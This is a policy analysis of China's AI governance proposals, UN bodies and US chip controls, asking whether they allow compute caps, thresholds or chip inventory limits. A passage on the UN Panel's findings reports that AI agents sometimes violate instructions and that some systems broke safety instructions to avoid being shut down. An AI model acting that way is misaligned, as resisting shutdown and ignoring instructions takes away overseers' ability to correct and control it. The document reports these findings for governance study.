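# China's official proposals for global AI governance and whether they leave room for limits on computing power

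## What a limit on computing power would ask of a government

Since 2023 the Chinese government has made several proposals for how countries should govern AI together. President Xi Jinping announced the first, the Global AI Governance Initiative, on 18 October 2023. A 13-point Global AI Governance Action Plan followed in Shanghai on 26 July 2025. Governments met there again on 16 July 2026 to sign the founding agreement of an intergovernmental body, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Chinese diplomats have also taken positions on AI at the United Nations.

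Over the same years, some researchers have proposed that countries agree to limit the computing power that goes into the most advanced AI systems. They fear that such systems could escape human control or help people do catastrophic harm, and they think computing power is the ingredient governments can most easily restrict. Such a limit would achieve little without China, whose companies build some of the world's strongest models. Whether the Chinese proposals leave room for one depends partly on the type of limit, since some types require far more of a government than others.

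### Why compute

"Compute" is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI systems, and it comes from specialised chips in data centres. Training, the stage at which a system learns from data, takes the most compute in building a model. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues for using compute as a tool of policy. Data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy and share, so nobody can reliably restrict access to them. Chips are physical objects, so a government can stop a shipment of them, count them, and count the calculations they perform. A large training run is also hard to hide, because it needs thousands of chips in one place and a lot of electricity.

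Very few firms can make these chips. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that print the finest circuits, TSMC of Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, and three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) produce the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Tracking how many new chips the world makes therefore requires monitoring only a small number of factories.

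Sastry and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses in limits on computing power. As algorithms improve, the same number of calculations produces a more capable model, so a fixed limit becomes less restrictive. A narrow model, such as a military one, may be dangerous even if it uses little compute. Controls also give those subject to them a reason to smuggle or to build their own supply chain. Sastry and colleagues warn that controls could also reduce privacy, leak commercial secrets and concentrate power, and they recommend exempting small-scale computing.

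### Three rules and one formula

Researchers measure training compute by counting floating-point operations (FLOP), which are elementary calculations. Three rules use that count or a count of chips.

A **compute cap** forbids any training run that uses more than a set number of FLOP. A **compute threshold** allows runs above a set number of FLOP but imposes a duty on them, such as registering or testing the model. A **chip inventory limit** restricts how many AI chips a country or company may hold, whatever it does with them.

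These terms are not always used consistently. One published draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), uses "threshold" both for a level above which it prohibits further training of existing models and for a level above which an international authority monitors training. In the terms used here, the first is a cap. The United States briefly had a threshold in the sense used here. Under a rule of January 2025, as Faegre Drinker (2025) summarised it, export controls covered the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

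The amount of compute in a training run follows from four quantities:

training compute (FLOP) = number of chips × speed per chip (FLOP per second) × share of that speed achieved × time (seconds)

A cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each capable of 990 trillion operations a second, has a peak speed of 9.9 × 10^19 operations a second. In practice, chips spend much of a training run waiting for data from memory or from one another. At 35% of its peak, the cluster would perform about 3.5 × 10^19 operations a second and reach 10^26 FLOP in 2.9 million seconds, or roughly 33 days.

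Fewer chips can do the same training run if they work for longer, and a tenth as many H100s would finish it in eleven months. An inspector who counts chips can therefore work out the most that a country could have trained, but not what it did train. If a treaty allowed a company 100,000 H100-equivalents (a unit that measures different chips by the computing capacity of one H100), the company could carry out eleven runs of 10^26 FLOP in a year at the same 35%, or one run eleven times as large. A cap of 10^26 FLOP per run would prevent the one large run but permit any number of smaller ones side by side.

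A cap affects only the few developers who train the largest models, while an inventory limit affects everyone who needs chips, including companies that run finished models for hospitals or factories. An inventory limit therefore interferes much more with a government's plans to spread AI throughout its economy.

### What an outsider would have to see

A threshold is the easiest of the three for a government to accept because it can adopt one alone, by ordering its developers or cloud companies to report large runs, without foreign inspection. Other countries would have to trust the reports or search for unreported runs, and searching is as hard as checking a cap.

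To check a cap on computing power, outsiders have to know what the chips were calculating. The regime that Koopmanschap and Barten consider technically sufficient puts every AI chip in a monitored facility, to which inspectors at first have continuing physical access. Tamper-proof cameras and gauges on power and network traffic record activity, and the inspectors rerun declared workloads to see whether the results match. Where doubt remains, they switch the hardware off and verify that it stays off. For now, this requires letting foreigners into companies' data centres, though cryptographic methods may one day make verification easier to accept by proving what a chip did without exposing the developer's secrets.

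Under an inventory limit, inspectors don't need to see the developer's workload, but they do need a complete count of chips. A cap requires much of the same count, because inspectors can't monitor a run on chips they haven't located. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says governments can be confident that no covert dangerous project exists if nearly all AI chips are accounted for and verifiably in use for something else.

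The count covers the chips a country declares on joining, the new ones that leave the factories, and any that it hides. New chips are the easiest to count, for the reason already given, except those a country makes for itself. China would have to open its chip plants to inspection, and the regime in *How to Catch a GPU* would halt production at any plant that inspectors cannot track.

Existing stocks of chips are harder to account for. Epoch AI, a research group whose figures Koopmanschap and Barten use, estimates that the world holds 20.2 million frontier AI chips. It has traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. It attributes 1.12 million of the remaining 4.5 million to China, without identifying which companies own them. Its catalogue of data centres, which covers only large sites, accounts for 15% of the total. Satellite images reliably show data centres that draw more than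 about 10 megawatts, enough for some 10,000 H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones.

How much this matters depends on where a cap is set. By the formula above, a hidden site of 10,000 H100s needs eleven months to reach 10^26 FLOP, which leaves time for a whistleblower or an intelligence service to notice. The same site would reach a cap of 10^24 FLOP in just over three days. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude more generally that, as the permitted level falls, finding hidden chips is the first task to become impossible. They assess only technical feasibility and set aside legal, commercial and sovereignty objections, which Beijing would probably raise first.

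### American chip controls in late 2026

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, and several clauses on computing power in China's proposals make sense only as replies to that policy.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, runs the controls. Until January 2026, it reviewed applications to export high-end AI chips to China with a presumption of refusal. Under a rule published in the Federal Register (2026) on 15 January, it now decides case by case on Nvidia's H200, a strong chip but not the company's best, and on equivalent chips. The ceiling is a "total processing performance" (TPP) of 21,000, compared with 15,840 for Nvidia's H100. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) describes the conditions. An exporter may ship to China and Macau no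 more than half the number of chips it ships to customers in the United States, an independent American laboratory must test the chips, and the buyer must screen anyone who uses them remotely. A 25% US tariff also applies. Chinese-owned companies in third countries still face a presumption of refusal, and Nvidia's most advanced chips remain off limits to China.

The US tightened its export controls again in November. Until then, they did not stop a foreign data centre from renting its computing power to a customer barred from receiving the chips, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) narrowed that gap with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November. Exporters now need a licence if they know that the chips will go to a data centre,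 anywhere in the world, that supplies a significant volume of compute to firms headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops, are exempt. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold for a significant volume at 12 million TPP, or about 758 H100s. In the worked example above, that many chips would need twelve years to reach 10^26 FLOP, so the rule covers far more than record-size training runs. The rule also requires licences for chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and formally rescinds the January 2025 rule with the 10^26 threshold, which BIS never enforced.

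Congress may go further. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) mentions Senate proposals to have the Commerce Department track AI chips, an idea that has caused a separate dispute with Beijing.

Nvidia and Beijing have both held up trade in the permitted chips. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed data-centre products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), and in mid-November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced without explanation that the shipments had stopped. Beijing had already restricted imports to reduce its dependence on American technology. Around 600,000 H200s, six times the number of chips in the worked example, were sitting in Hong Kong because Chinese authorities had withheld approval for large-scale imports. These restrictions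 do limit China's supply of chips, but their purpose is to build up domestic production, and they are not evidence that Beijing would accept a ceiling on its total computing power.

The United States imposes its controls on another country, whereas a mutual treaty limit would bind the United States too. In January, BIS justified its new licensing policy by the need to maintain American "technological superiority" and explained that the conditions should keep the destination country's advanced computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States. A Chinese official who reads a proposal to count and restrict AI chips therefore has some reason to suspect that it has the same aim.

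### Who speaks for China

The Communist Party stands above the state in China, and Xi Jinping leads both, as the party's general secretary and as president. When Xi announces a proposal in person, as with the 2023 Initiative, officials below him repeat its language for years. Such texts carry the most authority but tend to be the least specific. The premier, Li Qiang, heads the State Council, China's cabinet, whose plans and regulations direct ministries and provinces. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs speaks to other governments. Its position papers are carefully prepared, while a spokesperson's answer at a press briefing gives the official position on that day's question and may be a sentence or two long.

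The Cyberspace Administration of China regulates the internet and much of AI. Companies inside the country have to obey its rules, so the rules are better evidence than a speech of how Beijing might administer a limit on computing power. They do not commit China to anything abroad, which would require a treaty. The State Council negotiates and signs treaties, and the Standing Committee of the legislature, the National People's Congress, decides whether to ratify the important ones.

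Some professors, heads of state-backed laboratories and members of expert committees advise ministries, and some have taken positions that go well beyond anything the government has endorsed. In March 2024, Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, a Turing Award winner, joined Western scientists in Beijing in calling for red lines that AI development should not cross. Such a statement is good evidence of which ideas reach officials, but it does not make those ideas policy. Foreign readers hoping for Chinese agreement can easily mistake an adviser's view for the state's.

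### Four questions for every text

A Chinese text can help or hinder any of the three rules without naming it. The answers to four questions show how much room the texts leave for these rules.

1. **Does it accept limits on developing AI, or only on using it?** A compute cap stops someone from building a system. A ban on particular uses, such as letting AI decide on a nuclear launch, leaves developers free to train whatever they like, and a government can welcome the ban and refuse the cap without contradicting itself.

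2. **Does it treat compute as something to expand, share or restrain?** A promise of more data centres for poorer countries sits badly with a worldwide ceiling on chips. It conflicts much less with a cap that only the largest training runs would ever reach.

3. **Does it allow outside checks?** National reporting may be enough for a threshold. A cap or an inventory limit between rivals needs someone from outside to look, whether at workloads, at chip plants or at stocks.

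4. **Does it create a body that could bind both China and the United States?** Both countries would have to be members, and the body would need the power to make decisions that hold even when one of them objects. A forum for discussion can prepare the ground for a limit, but it cannot impose one, and an organisation that Washington stays out of cannot limit American compute at all.

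## The Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023

### From a speech in Beijing to a UN document

Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in Beijing on 18 October 2023, at the opening of the third Belt and Road Forum, a summit about the infrastructure that China builds and finances abroad (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, *Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony*, 2023). His speech, *Building an Open, Inclusive and Interconnected World For Common Development* (2023), included two sentences on AI, under the fifth of eight promised steps and next to a plan for joint laboratories. Earlier in the speech, he declared China's opposition to "unilateral sanctions, economic coercion and decoupling", and the Initiative contains similar language.

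The full text consists of a preamble and eleven proposals. The Foreign Ministry posted the English version, *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), on 20 October. The United States had announced tighter curbs on AI chip exports to China the day before Xi spoke, as International Business Times noted, and Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper, presented the Initiative against that background. Eleven proposals take more than a day to draft, so the Initiative is unlikely to have been a reply to that particular rule. But the drafters clearly had in mind the policy behind it, which was already a year old.

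On 23 October China's ambassador to the United Nations, Zhang Jun, sent the Initiative to the Secretary-General and asked him to circulate it. The UN did so a week later as General Assembly document A/78/565, *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (2023). Member states routinely circulate letters this way. No country voted on the text, and it binds nobody, including China. Zhang filed it under five agenda items, including one on the convention that bans states from developing biological weapons. He didn't explain this choice, but the Initiative's clause on terrorists who misuse AI is probably a better explanation than interest in a similar ban on AI.

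China still uses the Initiative as its reference text. In UNCTAD's *Contribution by China* (2025), a November 2025 submission to the UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development, China listed the Initiative first, in unchanged wording, ahead of three newer documents. *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (2026), delivered in July, still described China's AI diplomacy as beginning with the Initiative. SESEC, a European office that follows Chinese standards, reported that Gao Lin of the Cyberspace Administration also wanted it to guide the drafting of technical standards in China.

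### What China opposes

Most of the material against limits is in the fourth proposal, on equality. In that proposal and the second, on sovereignty, the official English differs from the ministry's Chinese text, *全球人工智能治理倡议*.

| Official English | Chinese | Literal translation |
|---|---|---|
| countries "should have equal rights to develop and use AI" | 都有平等发展和利用人工智能的权利 | all have the right to develop and use AI equally |
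| "obstruct other countries from developing AI" | 恶意阻挠他国人工智能发展 | maliciously obstruct other countries' AI development |
| "disrupting the global AI supply chain" | 恶意阻断全球人工智能供应链 | maliciously cutting off the global AI supply chain |
| "We call for" (of open-source release) | 鼓励 | encourage |
| "strictly abide by their laws" | 严格遵守他国法律，接受他国法律管辖 | strictly abide by other countries' laws and accept their jurisdiction |

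The Initiative's English version twice omits the word "maliciously". In *Beijing's Vision of Global AI Governance*, Sihao Huang, then a doctoral student at Oxford, traces the word to a Chinese position paper of November 2022, which denounced the "malicious obstruction" of other countries' technological development. In July 2023 Zhang told the UN Security Council that "a certain developed country" was building "exclusive small clubs" to preserve its technological hegemony and was maliciously obstructing others (*2023 Remarks by Ambassador Zhang at the UNSC Briefing on AI*). The same complaint appeared in the Initiative three months later, without the reference to a country. Huang and The Diplomat (2023) therefore read the clause as an attack on American chip controls, and the evidence for this is strong.

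If the clause is aimed at chip controls, it is weaker evidence of China's position on a treaty limit. China objects to "exclusive" groups and "unilateral" coercive measures. A compute cap that also bound the United States, under a treaty open to all countries, would be neither exclusive nor unilateral.

A cap agreed by a few powers and enforced on the rest is harder to defend. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes roughly this, with a cap of 10^24 FLOP and required approval and monitoring from 10^22 FLOP upwards. The United States and China would at first make up the executive council, which other countries could join, and the pressure on reluctant countries would include sanctions and visa bans. China would help govern the agreement, so it could not easily call itself a victim. But an Indian or Brazilian company that wanted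 to train a larger model could quote the 2023 Initiative against Beijing, which has spent years presenting itself as the advocate of developing countries.

The ninth proposal covers procedure. Countries should proceed by "consensus-based decision-making", take "a gradual approach" and show "full respect for differences in policies and practices". Participants could agree on a strict rule by consensus, but any one of them could hold it up. A gradual approach suits a compute threshold, which governments could adopt first and tighten later. Respect for national differences is the hardest of the three to reconcile with a cap, because a cap applies one number everywhere. That phrase already appeared in the 2019 principles of a government-appointed expert group, translated in DigiChina's *Chinese Expert Group Offers 'Governance Principles' for 'Responsible AI'*.

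The sovereignty clause is narrower than its reputation suggests. Suppliers selling AI products and services abroad should obey the laws of the customer's country, and countries should not use AI to interfere in one another's affairs. The clause does not mention foreign inspectors in data centres. Huang noticed that sovereignty had become a separate principle for the first time and expected it to become central to Chinese AI diplomacy. Beijing may well refuse inspections on grounds of sovereignty, but it would be relying more on its general foreign policy than on this clause.

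Open-source release is compatible with a cap on computing power, since a company can train a model below the cap and then publish it. But it makes the cap harder to maintain, because anyone who downloads the model can train it further. Several training runs that each stay below the cap may together exceed it, unless the rule counts the compute already used.

### Two readings of "equal rights"

A treaty that forbade every country to train a model with more than 10^24 FLOP would violate an equal right to develop AI if that right means freedom to develop AI without limits, but not if it means only that every country must face the same limits.

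On a strict reading, any ceiling on development breaches the right to develop AI, even if countries may still use existing systems. The Chinese wording slightly supports this reading, because countries "have" the right in Chinese but "should have" it in English. The eleventh proposal also supports it by adding "equal opportunities" and help for developing countries to close the gap in AI. The Shanghai Declaration of July 2024, which China included in its 2025 submission, refers to a right of all countries to "independent development".

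At the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, Wu Zhaohui, China's vice minister of science and technology, repeated the phrase about equal rights. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) interprets the phrase as an implicit warning "against restrictive regimes", and China's position paper on AI governance as drawing "a red line against enforceable ceilings". Both interpretations seem to me to overstate the wording. Neither Chinese phrase mentions a ceiling, and the article itself describes Beijing as rejecting a framework that might "contain" China's progress, which sounds like a limit aimed at China. Reuters reported that in the same speech Wu also offered to contribute to "an international mechanism with global participation".

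On the other reading, the clause emphasizes *equal* and rules out only ceilings that apply to some countries but not others. "Size, strength, or social system" is then a list of grounds on which nobody may discriminate, the last of which fits China best. In the Chinese sentence, "equally" modifies the verbs, so the right is to develop and use AI on the same terms as everyone else. The eleventh proposal also asks for "equal rules" (规则平等), which means China accepts that there will be rules. The Shanghai Declaration repeats the request and adds "without any form of discrimination".

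Chinese officials have tended to explain the clause in this second sense. On the day of the launch, a spokesperson listed the Initiative's core components in *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023). The list includes the principle of equality and opposition to exclusive groups but omits the sentence on equal rights to develop AI. In March 2024 the foreign minister, Wang Yi, wanted all countries to take part in AI development "on equal terms", according to *Wang Yi on Global AI Governance* (2024). In the same remarks he attacked the "small yard, high fence", Washington's phrase for its technology controls.

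States have previously combined a right to develop a technology with limits on it. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which China joined in 1992, affirms an "inalienable right" to develop peaceful nuclear energy "without discrimination", and it also requires countries without nuclear weapons to accept inspections. Its rules are unequal, since it lets five countries, including China, keep their weapons.

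The second reading fits the wording better, but it does not make every uniform limit acceptable. Under the draft treaty with the 10^24 cap, people could go on using existing AI, including models trained with far more compute than that, but a country without such models could never build its own. The same rule would therefore give countries unequal opportunities, and the Initiative also mentions "equal opportunities". Limits on chip inventories raise this problem more sharply. A freeze at present holdings would preserve the lead of the United States, while an identical ceiling for each country would require American companies to give up far more chips than anyone else. A compute threshold is much less of a problem on either reading, because it bans no training run.

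No court or committee is responsible for interpreting the 2023 Initiative, so in practice Beijing can choose whichever reading suits it when someone proposes a limit on computing power.

### Human control, testing and a UN institution

The clause most useful to supporters of a limit on computing power is in the fifth proposal, which says developers should "ensure that AI always remains under human control". Read literally, "ensure" and "always" imply that if nobody knows how to control systems above some scale, developers must not build them. A cap on computing power would be one way to enforce that.

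The Initiative places this duty on "R&D entities" (研发主体), meaning companies and laboratories, whereas it gives the equal rights in the fourth proposal to "all countries". In the fifth proposal, no state promises to stop a developer who fails to meet the duty. The Chinese sentence also lists human control alongside better explainability and more accurate data as qualities that developers should keep improving, so human control looks more like a standard for good engineering than a condition for proceeding. The ministry's list of core components omits human control and includes only the weaker word "controllable".

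The third proposal calls on states to show restraint in military AI. It urges all countries, "especially major countries", to be "prudent and responsible" in researching and developing the technology as well as applying it, but it sets no limits.

Earlier Chinese texts went further. In 2021 a government-appointed committee published ethical norms that required AI to remain under human control and gave people the right to shut a system down at any time. CSET's *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021), a translation by a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the committee did not specify enforcement or penalties. At the Security Council in July 2023, Zhang wanted humanity to be able to "press the stop button at critical moments", and he urged leading technology companies to "avoid developing or using risky technologies" that could have serious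 consequences. These remarks are closer to a limit on development than anything in the Initiative, whose October text includes neither the stop button nor the advice to companies.

"Control" also has several meanings in Chinese policy. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German research institute, explains that "controllability" (可控) can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. Xi's speech of July 2026 was less ambiguous. He called for measures "to forestall loss of control", which Arcesati believes is his first known reference to that risk in AI specifically. The measures he listed were laws, monitoring and emergency response, which are tasks for governments. Arcesati doubts that he shares Western safety researchers' concern about AI systems pursuing goals of their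 own. After calling for human control, Xi warned against "overstretching the national security concept", repeating an old complaint about American controls.

The fifth proposal also supports "a testing and assessment system based on AI risk levels" and tiered management, the Chinese term for applying stricter rules to riskier systems. A compute threshold would fit easily here, because regulators need a way to sort models into tiers before testing them, and they can measure training compute early. But the proposal does not name a criterion for sorting models or an organisation to test them. The Shanghai Declaration encourages countries to set up such systems "in light of their national conditions", which suggests that each country would do its own testing. A cap on compute would not fit in the same way, because it stops a training run before there is a model to test.

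Under the Initiative, developers should also build technologies "that can be reviewed, monitored, and traced". These terms would be useful in a verification treaty, but here they describe the AI system, and the drafters did not specify who would review it. A developer might satisfy the clause by keeping good records for a Chinese regulator, whereas a compute cap needs foreign inspection.

In its last proposal, China supports "discussions within the United Nations framework to establish an international institution to govern AI", which would coordinate work on major issues of development, security and governance. Supporting discussions commits China to very little, and a coordinating institution need not have the power to forbid anything. Wang went further in March 2024, when he wanted the institution "set up". The General Assembly has since created a scientific panel and a dialogue among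 governments, neither of which can impose a limit. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) counts the testing and UN clauses among several signs of Chinese interest in cooperating on AI risk, together with a strong concern for equal access. That is a fair description of the text, but interest in cooperation does not imply interest in caps on computing power.

### The silence on compute

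The 2023 Initiative does not mention computing power, chips or data centres in either its English or its Chinese text. In October 2023 governments had barely begun to regulate AI by training compute. President Biden's executive order, which required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations, came twelve days after Xi's speech. Probably no one had proposed such regulation to the drafters, so the omission is not evidence that they would have refused it.

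The 2023 Initiative's omission of computing power is not evidence that Beijing consents to a cap either. Chinese officials can write about computing power when they want to, and the 2025 Action Plan calls for the world to build intelligent computing power (智能算力) faster. Beijing did not connect human control to FLOP, so anyone who cites the Initiative in support of a compute cap has to make that connection themselves.

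The Initiative's nearest reference to hardware is to the "global AI supply chain", which includes chips and which China wants to keep moving. A compute cap need not interfere with the chip trade, but a limit on chip inventories would, because it means stopping shipments to any country that has reached its ceiling. China objects in the Initiative to "unilateral" interference with the supply chain, so an agreed limit remains formally possible, but an inventory limit would restrict the trade that the clause was written to protect.

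## China at the United Nations and the AI summits, 2023 to 2026

### The "main channel"

In the last proposal of the 2023 Initiative, China supported discussions on an AI institution within the UN. Chinese officials have since settled on the formula that the UN should be the "main channel" (主渠道) for governing AI. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun repeated it on 15 September 2026, when a reporter asked about American technology leaders who wanted to slow AI development. According to *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026), a report by China's state news agency Xinhua, Guo added that countries should build a framework on "broad-based consensus" and that no country or company could find effective solutions alone.

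In practice, the formula means that rules for AI should come from bodies open to all 193 UN members, rather than from the G7 group of rich democracies or coalitions that Washington assembles. In November 2026, after reports that the United States had signed a declaration on AI with nine other countries, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning objected to ideological dividing lines and "closed and exclusive" circles. China made the same complaint in the 2023 Initiative.

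The UN also suits Beijing because each member state has one vote in the General Assembly, and most members are developing countries that, like China, want easier access to technology. In December 2021 the Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution against undue restrictions on exports of technology for peaceful use, although the United States and most of its allies voted against it.

China's position that the UN should be the main channel for AI governance does not rule out other channels. China has founded a separate organisation, WAICO, and in September 2026 it set up an AI dialogue with the United States. When a reporter asked whether that dialogue marked a change of position, Guo replied that the UN should remain the main channel and that China was also willing to talk to Washington directly (Global Times, *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude*,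 2026). A limit on computing power that two or three governments worked out elsewhere would therefore not contradict this position, provided that they brought it to the UN afterwards.

### What China has sponsored

China's most successful text at the UN is General Assembly resolution 78/311 of 1 July 2024, on international cooperation in AI capacity building. More than 140 countries co-sponsored it, including the United States, and the Assembly adopted it without a vote. It encourages richer countries to help poorer ones with infrastructure, training and technology. It also calls for a "non-discriminatory" business environment for AI, a mild version of China's complaint about export controls that the United States evidently found acceptable.

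Three months earlier, China had co-sponsored an American resolution, 78/265, on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI. It urges countries to stop using AI systems that they cannot operate in line with human rights law, but neither resolution restricts training.

On 25 September 2024, at a meeting in New York that China hosted with Zambia, Foreign Minister Wang Yi presented an AI capacity-building action plan. China offered to help developing countries build AI and digital infrastructure and promised them ten training programmes by the end of 2025. Safety is one of the plan's five goals.

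Three days before Wang's meeting, the General Assembly had adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital policy annexed to a broader declaration called the Pact for the Future. China submitted a position paper during the preparations and joined the consensus. A consensus text doesn't show who wrote which line, but the paragraphs on AI, as reproduced by ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, closely fit Chinese priorities. Governments undertake to increase access to compute, support "affordable compute resources" in developing countries and promote "robust human oversight" of AI. They will carry out the whole compact while "respecting national policies and priorities". That phrase closely resembles the 2023 Initiative's respect for national differences and is just as hard to reconcile with a cap on compute.

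All these texts treat computing power as something to share. Whether sharing conflicts with a limit depends on how high the limit is. A cap of 10^26 FLOP would hardly affect a developing country with a national cluster of 5,000 H100s, because the cluster would need about 22 months to reach it by the earlier formula. The same cluster would reach a cap of 10^24 FLOP in less than a week, and its owners would have good reason to think the promise of access was empty.

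On 17 June 2026 the State Council's information office presented a white paper restating the Chinese government's general approach, *More Just and Equitable Global Governance: China's Principles, Proposals and Actions*, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). A white paper from the cabinet commits the whole government to its language, which a ministry's position paper does not. Zhou Haibing, deputy head of the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, answered the question on AI at the launch. According to China Daily, Zhou spoke of multilateralism, openness and inclusiveness, and of "Chinese proposals to global development". The choice of speaker proves little, but it is consistent with a government that discusses AI abroad mainly as a matter of development.

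### How the UN Panel and the UN Dialogue work

The Global Digital Compact also created the two UN bodies that deal only with AI, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The UN General Assembly set their rules in resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*, which it adopted without a vote on 26 August 2025.

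The Panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General recommends them after an open call, and the Assembly appoints them. No country may have more than two members. China's are Jian Wang, the founder of Alibaba's cloud-computing business, and Haitao Song, who heads an AI research institute in Shanghai. The Assembly appointed the Panel in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. Each year the Panel publishes one summary report, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and it may add shorter briefs on particular subjects.

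The Dialogue meets for up to two days a year, and companies, researchers and civil society groups take part alongside governments. The Panel presents its report there. At the end, two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, write a summary in their own names, so governments don't have to agree on its wording.

Neither body can make binding rules, and the Assembly can only make recommendations to member states on a matter like this. A binding limit would need a treaty or a decision of the Security Council. The Assembly could call a conference to negotiate a treaty, while China and the United States could each veto a Council decision.

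Governments were cautious even about non-binding texts. A July 2025 draft of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* provided for "intergovernmental negotiations" on a declaration about the priorities of AI governance. Under the August version, the co-chairs of the second Dialogue will instead hold "intergovernmental consultations" on "common understandings". Neither version identifies the governments that wanted the change. But a treaty with inspectors is a long way off if states would not commit to negotiating a declaration.

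Military AI is outside the remit of both the Panel and the Dialogue. This matters more for a compute cap than for most other rules, because companies and armies use the same kind of chips for large training runs. If a cap covered only civilian AI, either side could move its largest run into a military programme, and inspectors could not look for hidden chips on military sites. A treaty conference could choose to cover military AI, but neither body can do the preparatory work on it.

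### Geneva, July 2026

The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry et al., 2026) describes it as the first international forum on AI to bring together all 193 UN member states, while the European Union's diplomatic service counts representatives from more than 170 countries (EEAS, *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, 2026). Either figure is far higher than the number of countries at any of the AI summits.

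China's ambassador in Geneva, Jia Guide, spoke in the session on "Bridging AI Divides". According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China's Permanent Representative to the United Nations Office at Geneva* (2026), Jia repeated the formula about the main channel and asked the meeting to focus on capacity building. He also defined "digital sovereignty" as a country's right to choose AI products independently "without being coerced into taking sides". Defined this way, digital sovereignty is a right to buy Chinese AI without being punished by the United States, and it has little to do with keeping foreign inspectors out of data centres.

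The term may broaden. Two weeks later, China proposed respect for digital sovereignty as a new principle in a position paper on cyber governance, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China Releases Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance* (2026). It had earlier proposed the principle of cyber sovereignty, which holds that each state controls the internet on its own territory. If Beijing develops digital sovereignty in the same direction, it will have an argument against the monitoring of chips in China.

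The United States sent a White House adviser, Katie Strickland, who spoke about adoption and economic growth. Before the meeting, the organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions, and Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity building first. Most other groups put safety first. China therefore did not have to push the Dialogue towards development, because most of the governments there already shared that priority.

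That week, at a neighbouring UN event, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research body under the industry ministry, invited foreign organisations to pool their benchmarks and their capacity to evaluate large models. Shared tests would help with tiered management but not with a cap on computing power.

### What the Panel found about compute and control

The Panel published its first findings on 1 July, in the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). According to the report, in 2025 the United States had 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters, China had 15% and all other countries together had 10%. Two governments therefore have jurisdiction over about nine-tenths of the computing power in these clusters. The ranking leaves out smaller and secret sites, so it reveals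 little about hidden computing power.

The Panel's reasoning about access to computing power weighs against limits on chips. Its members argue that countries increasingly need computing power within their own borders for autonomy, leverage and national security. They also expect that wider access would weaken the coercive power of suppliers who can withdraw it. A Chinese diplomat could cite both points in a debate on export controls or a chip inventory limit.

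The Panel's passages on risk support the case for limits. It finds that "reliable methods for retaining control over highly autonomous AI systems are lacking" and that AI agents, which act on their own to reach a goal, already violate instructions in some cases. In laboratory tests, some systems have broken their safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Companies set their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and nobody outside the companies verifies them. The Panel warns that the gap between rapidly improving capabilities and methods of managing risk "may lead to catastrophic outcomes".

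The Panel's finding adds a premise missing from the 2023 Initiative's clause on human control. If the methods for keeping highly autonomous systems under control do not exist yet, the clause, read literally, implies that developers should wait. Beijing has not drawn that conclusion. The Panel's two Chinese members sit as individuals and need not endorse every point in the report, so their membership is not grounds for attributing the finding to Beijing.

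The Panel doesn't draw the conclusion either. Tanner and colleagues report that its co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, declined to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence. Tech Policy Press' *UN scientific panel warns of AI concentration* criticises the Panel for describing how few companies control compute without proposing any reform that would redistribute it. The Panel will publish its first comprehensive report in 2027, according to the United Nations (2026).

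### Which summit texts China signed

Outside the UN, governments have written joint texts, none of them binding, at a series of AI summits that began at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023.

| Text | China | United States | Relevance to a limit on development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | signed | signed | Warning of "serious, even catastrophic, harm"; no limit |
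| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | did not sign | signed | Plan for shared thresholds of severe risk |
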